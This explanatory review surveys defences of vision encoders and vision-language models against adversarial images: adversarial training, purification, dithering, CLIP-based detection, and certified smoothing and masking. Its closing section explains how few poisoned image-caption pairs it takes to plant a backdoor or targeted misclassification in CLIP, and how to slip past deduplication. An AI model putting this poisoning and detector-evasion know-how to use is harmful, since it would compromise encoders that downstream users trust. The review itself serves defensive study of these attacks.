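| DAFT | COCO, with captions | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 76.4 → 57.4 | FARE 21.6 → 23.0 |
| AdvFLYP | 1 million web images with texts | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 62.0 → 55.8 | PMG-AFT 33.9 → 37.7 |
| SAFT | Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 52.7 → 55.3 * | TGA-ZSR 28.9 → 30.1 |

\* Zhang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their "ordinary" CLIP on clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures, so this isn't a gain over the released model.

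PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR extend TeCoA. PMG-AFT keeps the model's class probabilities close to the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR does the same for attention maps. All the robust scores were measured with AutoAttack or its main components.

The improvements over the best rival are between one and four percentage points, and the choice of training data can matter more. The DAFT and CARE tests both include FARE on the same architecture at the same budget, and all 11 datasets in the DAFT test are among the 13 in the CARE test. On those 11, FARE averaged 31.0% under attack after training on ImageNet, but 21.6% after training on the smaller COCO. The test images and training settings weren't identical, but the nine-point gap is much larger than DAFT's 1.4-point lead. Xing and colleagues also found that adding web images steadily improved AdvFLYP.

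Training on ImageNet can also make a method look more robust than it is. PMG-AFT, which trained on ImageNet, scored 39.4% there under a PGD attack, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP. AdvFLYP scored slightly higher on the other four datasets in that test, which use ImageNet-style classes but different kinds of picture.

### Two reasons to distrust an average

In one of CARE's 13 datasets, the task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour, so guessing scores about 50%. FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. It was probably giving nearly every image the same answer, which leaves an attacker little to change. Without that dataset, FARE's average falls from 32.4% to 31.0% while CARE's stays at 34.5%, so CARE's lead grows from about 2 percentage points to 3.5.

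When Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, it kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, better than every method they compared it with except the full AdvFLYP, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. This gap suggests gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues, however, report 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same budget, after training it on Tiny-ImageNet. Different training data might explain part of this, but some of their other scores look odd. They report PMG-AFT's accuracy on ImageNet as 15.0% under PGD and 19.2% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss, so it may share the weakness. Someone should train SAFT on ImageNet and attack it with the setup that broke TGA-ZSR.

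### Using attacked images from the start

Adversarial fine-tuning takes an encoder trained without attacks and makes it more robust, usually using about a million images. Adversarial pre-training uses the encoder's original training task and a web-scale dataset, with attacked images throughout. The two main examples are AdvXL and Double Visual Defense.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes AdvXL as a two-stage training method. It first trains an encoder to match attacked web images with their texts, then fine-tunes it adversarially on ImageNet classes. AdvXL's developers also released encoders trained only through the first stage, which Malik and colleagues call AdvXLCLIP.

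Double Visual Defense starts with an encoder called ΔCLIP, a large vision transformer (ViT-H/14). Its training data is DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, with an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. The text encoder learns from clean data beforehand and then stays frozen. The image encoder trains in three stages:

| Stage | Image size (pixels) | Images processed | PGD steps per image | Training budget |
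|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Starting with small images greatly reduces computation. With 14-pixel patches, a 112-pixel image has 64 patches and a 336-pixel image has 576, so most of the training runs on sequences one-ninth as long. Even so, training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and processed 5.76 billion images, about 2,250 times as many as FARE's fine-tuning.

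The results below are zero-shot accuracies, with attacks at 4/255. FARE's training budget was also 4/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP, clean (%) | FARE, clean (%) | FARE, attacked (%) | ΔCLIP, clean (%) | ΔCLIP, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 46.1 | 21.6 |
| Car models | 79.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
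| Aircraft models | 33.3 | 22.0 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| Satellite images | 61.4 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

On car images, ΔCLIP was more accurate under attack than ordinary CLIP was on clean images. On satellite images, ΔCLIP was less accurate under attack than FARE, so web-scale training doesn't protect against attacks on every kind of image.

The comparison favours ΔCLIP because it is a larger model, uses larger images and was trained on different data. The data can also put it at a disadvantage. An undefended CLIP-type encoder trained on another public web dataset scored 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP, so the gap between ΔCLIP and OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A may have little to do with adversarial training.

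### A fairer comparison of the two routes

Malik and colleagues removed the difference in encoder size by using AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture (ViT-L/14) as the CLIP and FARE encoders. They built LLaVA-1.5 models with several encoders, and FARE was retrained for the larger images that this version of LLaVA uses. They then attacked the models at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used to train the encoders, with the staged attack from Schlarmann and colleagues.

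| Encoder | How it was hardened | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Not hardened | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Trained from scratch on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Pre-trained on web data, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
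| AdvXLCLIP-L | Pre-trained on web data only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by about 28 CIDEr points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also did better on clean images.

AdvXL's final ImageNet stage seems to make the encoder less useful in a vision-language model. The H-size encoder scored 42.3% on clean questions about text in images (TextVQA) before that stage and 21.0% after. Its average caption score under attack also fell, from 44.2 to 32.9. Adapting the encoder to 1,000 object classes may remove details that LLaVA needs, much as TeCoA does.

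Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower robustness to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, which they describe as a hard ceiling. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this requirement, because AdvXLCLIP-L was trained without it but also had far more adversarial training on much more varied images. FARE's results differ by nine points depending on its training data, so data could explain a large part of the gap. A better test would train an encoder with FARE's loss on web-scale data for as long as AdvXL was trained.

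Malik and colleagues also propose a low-compute test for choosing an encoder before building a whole vision-language model. They fit a single matrix that maps a robust encoder's embeddings onto CLIP's, then measure zero-shot accuracy under a weak attack. Encoders pre-trained on web data did much better than those trained only on ImageNet. The idea is sensible, but they built LLaVA models with only three of the six robust encoders they tested, so there is little evidence of how well the test predicts the finished model's performance.

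### Hardening the vision-language model as well

A developer can also attack the images while the language model learns to follow instructions about them. Malik and colleagues found that this lowered an ordinary LLaVA's scores on clean images, from 100.3 to 54.8 for captioning and from 54.5% to 36.5% for question answering. Both scores were zero under attack. *Double Visual Defense* reports that the same approach "results in a completely crashed model". The likely reason is that attacks on a fragile encoder replace the useful information in an image with misleading information, so the language model learns to answer from something close to noise.

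With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the extra training raised the captioning score under the same attack at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5, and the question-answering score from 25.9% to 30.2%. The clean scores fell from 96.1 to 92.1 for captioning and from 51.9% to 49.4% for question answering. This trade-off is poor for captioning, which lost more without an attack than it gained under one, but reasonable for question answering.

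The two studies' results conflict on whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. When Malik and colleagues did so, the caption score under attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP's encoder at one-twentieth of the normal learning rate, and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, rose from 41.1% to 52.4% under attack at 8/255. The low learning rate may have protected what the encoder had already learned, but the two studies also used different models and training budgets.

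### What a developer gives up

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, more on some tasks than others. In Schlarmann and colleagues' LLaVA test, using FARE trained at 4/255 lowered the score from 74.5% to 68.3% on VQAv2 (a relative drop of 8%) and from 37.1% to 27.6% on TextVQA (26%). Reading depends on small details, and training an encoder to ignore small pixel changes may make it ignore some of those details too. Jia and colleagues found that hardened encoders can also be worse at recognising unusual pictures.

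Adversarial training also makes mistakes about what is in an image more common. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present, LLaVA scored 85.9 with ordinary CLIP, 75.0 with TeCoA, 77.8 with FARE and 84.8 with ΔCLIP.

Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. If C is the clean score a defence costs and R is the score it adds under attack, the defence improves the average once the share of attacked images exceeds

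C / (C + R).

In the captioning comparison by Malik and colleagues, FARE lowers the score on clean images by 12.8 points and raises it on attacked images by 11.9, so it improves the average only if more than about 52% of images are attacked. AdvXLCLIP-L loses 4.2 points on clean images and gains 40.5 on attacked ones, so its threshold is about 9%. Few systems face white-box attacks on even 9% of their images. But an average is the wrong measure where one wrong answer could be disastrous, so a defence might be justified at a far lower attack rate for a content filter or a robot.

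Adversarial pre-training avoids much of the loss in accuracy but requires more computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. But only one organisation has to do this training, since others can download the trained encoder. Malik and colleagues, for example, used AdvXL encoders that were already public.

FARE's main advantage is that it keeps embeddings close to CLIP's, so a developer can leave the existing projector and language model unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models can replace ordinary CLIP and LLaVA directly in many cases. That is reasonable for zero-shot classification, where ΔCLIP comes with its own text encoder, or if a developer replaces the whole of LLaVA. But a head or projector fitted to OpenAI's embeddings won't work with ΔCLIP's, and a search engine would have to embed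 its whole image collection again.

### Attacks larger than the training budget

Some robustness remains beyond the training budget, but it can decline quickly. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, had an average accuracy under AutoAttack of 37.7% at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

Robustness also depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 encoders with FARE, TeCoA and CARE at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Each score here is the average of ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the other 13 datasets. When the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255, FARE's score fell from 44.6% to 18.6%, TeCoA's from 53.0% to 32.2%, and CARE's from 56.2% to 35.3%. Retraining CARE at 4/255 raised its score at that budget to 40.8% but lowered its clean score from 72.2% to 70.2%.

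Forcing a model to output an exact sentence is harder than causing any error, so defended models resist it at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues tried six sentences on ten images each:

| Vision-language model | Success at 4/255 (%) | Success at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 100 | 100 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 0 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 0 | 65.0 |
| ΔCLIP and adversarial instruction training at 4/255 | 0 | 20.0 |
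| ΔCLIP and adversarial instruction training at 8/255 | 0 | 3.3 |

The last figure represents two successes in 60 attempts, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. TeCoA's result also looks better than it is, because a model that describes the wrong scene passes the test as long as it doesn't produce the attacker's sentence. TeCoA's captions under the 4/255 attack scored only 65, compared with 80 for FARE and 121 for ΔCLIP without the extra training.

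The number of attack steps may matter as much as the budget. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000-step attacks against FARE at a budget of 8/255 and succeeded at most 10% of the time on five of the six sentences. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps at the same budget, and their attacks largely succeeded. They also used a retrained version of FARE and different target captions, which may explain part of the difference.

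At 16/255, perturbations made against the most robust models began to contain visible parts of the target sentence, so the attack had become partly typographic. Limiting pixel changes doesn't address typographic attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data but haven't tested this. All the training methods above defend against small changes spread over the image, so their results are weak evidence that they protect against a sticker or a handwritten note.

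### The gap for DINO and other encoders

Fu and Zhang list ten defences that change training, all for vision-language models. Two of them learn only a better text prompt, so they can't help an encoder that has no text input. TeCoA, CARE, DAFT, AdvFLYP, SAFT and ΔCLIP also need class names or captions, so they can't harden a DINO model without substantial changes.

FARE's loss needs only images, so a developer could apply it directly to DINOv2 or DINOv3. Researchers had already tried related training on older self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and BYOL. But the evidence from DINOv2 is discouraging. Kowalczuk and colleagues hardened a DINOv2 encoder, which then resisted attacks on its embeddings but failed when they attacked the classifier's output.

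FARE's theorem suggests one possible reason. It limits changes in cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to classify images, but a DINO classifier usually has a trained linear head. If the head gives a score of w · φ(x), moving the embedding by a distance d can change the score by up to ‖w‖d, so a head with large weights can turn a small movement into a wrong answer. DINO encoders also supply segmentation and depth heads with hundreds of patch tokens, so a defence that stabilises only the class token would leave those tasks unprotected.

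Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pre-training has to include text because scaling up with images alone isn't enough. They didn't test this, because their image-only encoders lacked more than text. Those encoders were trained on less data (ImageNet), and the one put into LLaVA was a Base-size model with fewer parameters. Adversarially pre-training a DINO model on more than a billion images would test the claim properly and show whether one adversarially trained encoder could protect classification, segmentation and depth estimation together. The defences for Segment Anything don't settle the second question, since ASAM wasn't designed to stop pixel attacks and Robust SAM adjusts only 512 parameters.

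## Can attacks be detected, removed or ruled out without retraining?

Cleaning an image before it reaches the encoder stops many attackers who don't know about the cleaning, but often fails against those who do. Detection is fast, but there is little evidence that it works against an attacker who also targets the detector. Mathematical proofs of robustness hold against every attacker, but only for changes far smaller than those in most tests, or for a single patch of limited size.

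Operators have good reason not to retrain an encoder, since their existing heads, projectors and search indexes may not work with the new one. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dithering Defense* that fine-tuning the encoder inside a vision-language model can break its alignment with the language model. Placing a defence in front of the encoder avoids this, and the operator can replace that defence at any time.

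### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. A purifier uses the same model to clean an image. It first mixes the suspect image x′ with random noise:

√α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α = 0.9. The defence multiplies each pixel value by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale is then about 0.06, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Defenders hope the model will rebuild the picture but not the perturbation, because it learned from ordinary images.

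*DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding more noise during purification lowers accuracy on clean images because the model rebuilds them less faithfully, while adding too little makes the purifier easier to attack. Purification also rarely restores the original image exactly. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), it mostly smooths perturbations instead of reversing them.

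### How stronger attacks broke it

Purification looked very robust in early tests, partly because it is hard to attack properly. The attacker needs gradients through dozens of denoising steps, and the random noise makes each gradient different. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one attack whose gradients worked no better than random noise. A second attack succeeded, but took two days on two A100 GPUs.

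The usual shortcut is to treat the defence as if it returned its input unchanged. This works reasonably well for blur and JPEG compression, but not for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images too much.

Better attacks and stricter tests have since lowered the measured robustness. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure, a well-known purifier, with full gradients averaged over many random runs. DiffPure's accuracy was 45.83% under attack and 90.49% on clean images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random noise that the purifier would use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% robust accuracy in that setting. Real attackers can't usually predict the noise, but the result suggests that much of the protection came from randomness rather than from removing the perturbation.

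An attacker may not need to predict the noise if they can submit the same image repeatedly. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that testing each image only once understates this risk. An image that gets past the purifier 20% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. For example, some code rounded the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, and some ignored part of the path from the input to the output. When they fixed these errors and allowed repeated attempts, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also argue on theoretical grounds that an accurate attack manipulates the diffusion model too, so that the model itself produces a harmful image.

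Purifying several copies of an image and taking a majority vote helped against ordinary attacks. But Kassis and colleagues lowered accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with voting, by using smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. Their attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result isn't directly comparable with scores at a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

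Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers, while its own method and another recent one stayed substantially more robust. Independent researchers should attack these two newer purifiers before anyone relies on them, because the errors in earlier tests went unnoticed for so long.

### Purifying what an AI agent sees

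Purification can still help against attackers who don't expect it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*) tested it on an agent that used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to choose between five products on a web page. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. They altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, enough to be visible, and optimised the change to survive resizing and compression.

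A fast version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. At settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, JPEG compression, coarser colours and random noise kept at most 40.0% accuracy on attacked pages. Stronger JPEG compression kept 68.3%, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

Many purifiers shrink the input to 256 × 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. On photographs containing text, this lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points, because the text became hard to read. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points.

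This accuracy takes time. Purifying a web page once took 45.57 seconds with the official 200-step procedure and 1.05 seconds with the fast version. The agent combined four purifications per page, so even the fast version needs about 4 seconds if they run one after another. The 4.0-point loss on text photographs was measured with a vote over 20 purifications at 1.41 seconds each, or about 28 seconds per image. Other purifiers are faster on small images, and *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds for an ImageNet picture.

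A defence can be much less effective against an attacker who knows about it. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Including the compression step when optimising the attack raised the rate to 53.3%.

### Multi-level dithering

Dithering reduces the number of colours in an image while preserving its average brightness. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't yet processed. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the method lowers the next pixel by 7/16 of that, about 12, and spreads the rest over three pixels in the row below. A perturbation of a few grey levels mostly disappears in the rounding or gets scattered.

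Belousov and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 ViT-S with a perturbation budget of only 3/255. Some versions blur the image after dithering. The figures below are classification accuracies. The SIA attack averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. In the last column, the attacker knew about the rounding.

| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | SIA (%) | SIA, informed attacker (%) |
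|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| JPEG | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 | – |
| Diffusion, low noise | 95.5 | 46.3 | 2.2 | – |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | – |
| Blur alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |

Dithering with blur was as accurate as high-noise diffusion under SIA and 10 points more accurate on clean images, and it needs no neural network. Blur alone did nearly as well as dithering with blur against PGD, so dithering helped mainly against SIA.

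The defence also helped PaliGemma. On open questions, SIA cut accuracy from 77.1% to 32.7%. With three-level dithering and no blur, accuracy was 69.2% on clean images and 62.2% under attack.

Belousov and colleagues conclude that dithering stays effective against an attacker who knows about it, but their test is weak. The informed attack simulates the rounding but not the blur, although an attacker could easily include the blur's exact gradient. When the attack rounded the image at every step, it failed even on the undefended model, which kept 91.61% accuracy instead of 0.39%. Rounding at about half the steps worked better and produced the figures in the table. A properly adapted attack, or one with the more common budget of 8/255, could lower those figures considerably.

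### Random noise and corrected embeddings

An even simpler defence is to add random noise to the image. Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, a model whose captions and answers are almost useless under attack. Noise raised its scores under attack to about the level of models with robust encoders and left clean performance largely intact. The gain persisted when the attack averaged its loss over many noisy copies of the image.

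Attacked embeddings seem less stable than clean ones, so noise tends to push them back towards the clean features. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, which left little for noise to correct.

Malik and colleagues write that these gains don't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. They call noise a "black-box" defence, but their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only the details of how the operator alters the image. They also tried warning LLaVA in the prompt that the image might be perturbed, but this barely helped without a robust encoder.

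Other defences correct CLIP's embedding. COLA maps the image embedding into the space spanned by the text embeddings of the possible classes. TTC adds a second perturbation to the image to move the embedding out of a position that the attack has made falsely stable. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, COLA averaged 46.2% accuracy under attack across nine datasets and TTC averaged 38.7%, compared with 17.8% for FARE and 2.4% for undefended CLIP. On clean images, COLA averaged 62.0%, slightly higher than undefended CLIP's 59.6%. However, the comparison used the mild attack described earlier. COLA also can't protect a DINO encoder, because it needs class texts.

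### Detecting attacked images with CLIP

Instead of cleaning an image, an operator can try to recognise that someone has altered it and refuse to process it. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP to do this for other classifiers. Their detector, A4D, relies on ten fixed prompts, such as "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It works as follows:

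1. Compute the cosine similarity between each prompt and each of 200 clean images from the same source as the images to be checked.
2. Rescale the similarities so that each prompt has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of the ten values that varies most among the clean images (their first principal component).
4. Apply the same rescaling and weights to each new image. A high score suggests an attack.

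The detector took 0.0091 seconds per image on one GPU. The table shows its AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. All the images came from Tiny-ImageNet, and the PGD, AutoAttack and Square attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier under attack | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Square (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) | DeepFool (%) |
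|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 98.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7 | 99.8 | 93.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |

The last two attacks are harder to detect because their perturbations follow the edges of objects, while the others look more like noise.

Krakover and colleagues do not report the error rates at a fixed threshold that an operator would need. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 98% would catch about 72% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 78% would catch about 11%. Even with the 98% detector, about 93% of alarms would be false if one image in 1,000 were an attack.

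The method is also less independent of known attacks than "zero-shot" suggests, because Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand based on how well they worked on a validation set. The wording matters a lot, since "A noisy image" separated clean and attacked images very poorly.

They didn't test an attacker who targets both the classifier and the detector. CLIP's weights and the ten prompts are public, and the score has a simple gradient, so an attacker could add the score to the loss and search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps the score low. The attacker wouldn't have the operator's 200 clean images, but similar images would probably give similar weights. If the protected system also uses CLIP, the attacker could copy the embedding of a harmless image, as in the "threat image" attack. If the embeddings matched perfectly, both images would get the same score,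 and no threshold could separate them.

### The proof behind randomised smoothing

A certified defence guarantees that no change to an image up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. The best-known general method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

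Suppose class A wins with probability p, so all the other classes together have probability 1 − p. This treats the problem as having two classes, A and not-A. An attacker now moves the image by a distance r in some direction. The derivation asks how far p could fall for the worst possible classifier:

1. Only movement along the attacker's direction changes the probabilities. The noise along that direction is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
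2. The worst classifier answers A wherever the noise is on the side away from the attack, and not-A beyond some cut-off. Any other arrangement with the same p would lose less when the image moves.
3. To give A probability p, the cut-off must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. After the move, the cut-off is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, so A's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
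5. A still wins if this exceeds one half, which happens whenever r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No attack with an L2 length below 0.64 can change the answer, however much the attacker knows.

This guarantee covers much smaller changes than the L∞ budgets in most tests allow. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every value changes by ε, the L2 length is ε√150,528, or about 388ε. A radius of 0.64 then allows a change of 0.64/388 ≈ 0.00165 per value, or about 0.4/255. Stored images use whole steps of 1/255, and the guarantee covers a one-step change to about 18% of the values.

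Guaranteeing 4/255 would require R ≈ 6.1. With p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 4.7, nearly five times the whole range from black to white. Raising p doesn't solve the problem either, because the system has to estimate p from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same answer, the provable radius at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence would be about 1.9, which corresponds to 1.25/255.

### Certifying a classifier that someone else trained

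Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise is as strong as in a purifier with α = 0.5. An operator can put a pre-trained denoiser in front of the classifier and treat the two as one model. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so the guarantee still holds, and neither part needs retraining.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a change of 0.5 is about 0.33/255 per value.

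This procedure resembles purification with a majority vote, which Kassis and colleagues defeated. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only perturbations inside the radius. Kassis and colleagues note that such guarantees need thousands of random samples per image. At 10 milliseconds per sample, 10,000 samples would take 100 seconds.

### Certifying against patches by masking

Masking provides a more practical guarantee against patches. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, works with any image classifier. The defender chooses mask positions so that, wherever a patch up to a stated size appears, at least one mask covers it completely.

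The system classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they differ, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and adds a second mask, trying each mask in turn. If all the two-mask versions of one of these images still give its minority answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that, before a patch is added, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. At least one mask hides the attacker's patch, so the classifier labels that masked image correctly even after a second mask is added. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer. If the majority is wrong, the correct answer is in the minority and passes the second round.

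With 36 mask positions, checking every pair takes 666 classifications. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image, or roughly 32 × 32 pixels. The proof holds whatever the patch contains, including a handwritten word that fits under the mask, but it doesn't cover a larger patch, several separate patches or faint noise over the whole image.

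### Certifying the embedding itself

Both guarantees above concern the answer of a finished classifier. A company that supplies only an encoder would want a guarantee for its embeddings, and the smoothing argument can provide one. Let u be a fixed direction, such as the embedding of the clean image or of a caption, and let s be the average cosine similarity between u and the embeddings of noisy copies. Rescaling the similarity to (1 + s)/2 gives a number between 0 and 1, which can take the place of p. After a change of L2 length r, the average similarity is at least

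2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − r/σ) − 1.

With s = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the similarity can't fall below about 0.48 for r = 0.32, or below 0 for r = 0.64. This bound could be useful for image retrieval or CLIP's zero-shot classification, which compare embeddings by angle. It is probably much less useful for a segmentation or depth head, because an embedding with a similarity of 0.48 to the original could still lead to a wrong output.

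The bound also has the same limits as the classifier's bound, including the need for thousands of samples and the tiny L∞ equivalent. The 2026 results for dithering, noise and purification are measured scores without such a guarantee, so a stronger attack could still lower them.

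## Can a hidden trigger be planted in an encoder, and can it be found?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few hundred image-text pairs to an encoder's training data, or by altering the finished weights and republishing them. Existing tools find many backdoors whose trigger is a small fixed patch. They are less reliable when the trigger covers the whole image, and most fail against a new kind of backdoor that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the encoder.

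Data poisoning and weight tampering suit different attackers. Someone who poisons data has no control over training and can't check whether the attack worked until the developer releases the model. Tampering with the weights lets an attacker test the backdoor first, but they then have to get people to download the file from an unofficial source.

### How captions bend an embedding

CLIP's training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so anyone who can add image-caption pairs to the training data can influence how the model embeds images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used this to make a model misclassify one particular image (targeted poisoning) or any image with a 16 × 16 checkerboard patch (a backdoor attack).

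Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a certain picture of a dog as a basketball. They add copies of the picture to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball. If they used only one caption, training could match the pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, leaving the image's embedding where it was. Varying the captions makes training more likely to move the image's embedding instead, because moving one image is easier than moving dozens of captions, especially when those captions also appear in the data with their proper images.

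To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same patch to many different photographs and pairs each one with a caption about the same subject. A beach, a bus and a cat might all have captions about basketball. The patch is the only thing the pictures share, so the encoder learns to place the embedding of any image with the patch near those of basketball captions. In one poisoned model, the embeddings of two images with the patch typically had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

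Dataset builders often remove duplicates automatically, but an attacker can get around this by adding faint noise to each copy or a few irrelevant words to its caption.

### How few images it takes

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million pairs from the web. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, or 300 images, produced a backdoor that worked about 50% of the time. Targeted poisoning needed only 0.0001%, or three images, to succeed 40% of the time. (These are the two CLIP results in the older review by Guo and colleagues. The models were small reproductions of CLIP, not OpenAI's own.)

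They also poisoned 15 images in a dataset of 15 million pairs, again 0.0001%, and succeeded 20% of the time. This was half the success rate on the smaller dataset, even though the attacker had five times as many poisoned images. They still conclude that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, planted much more reliable backdoors in the same dataset.

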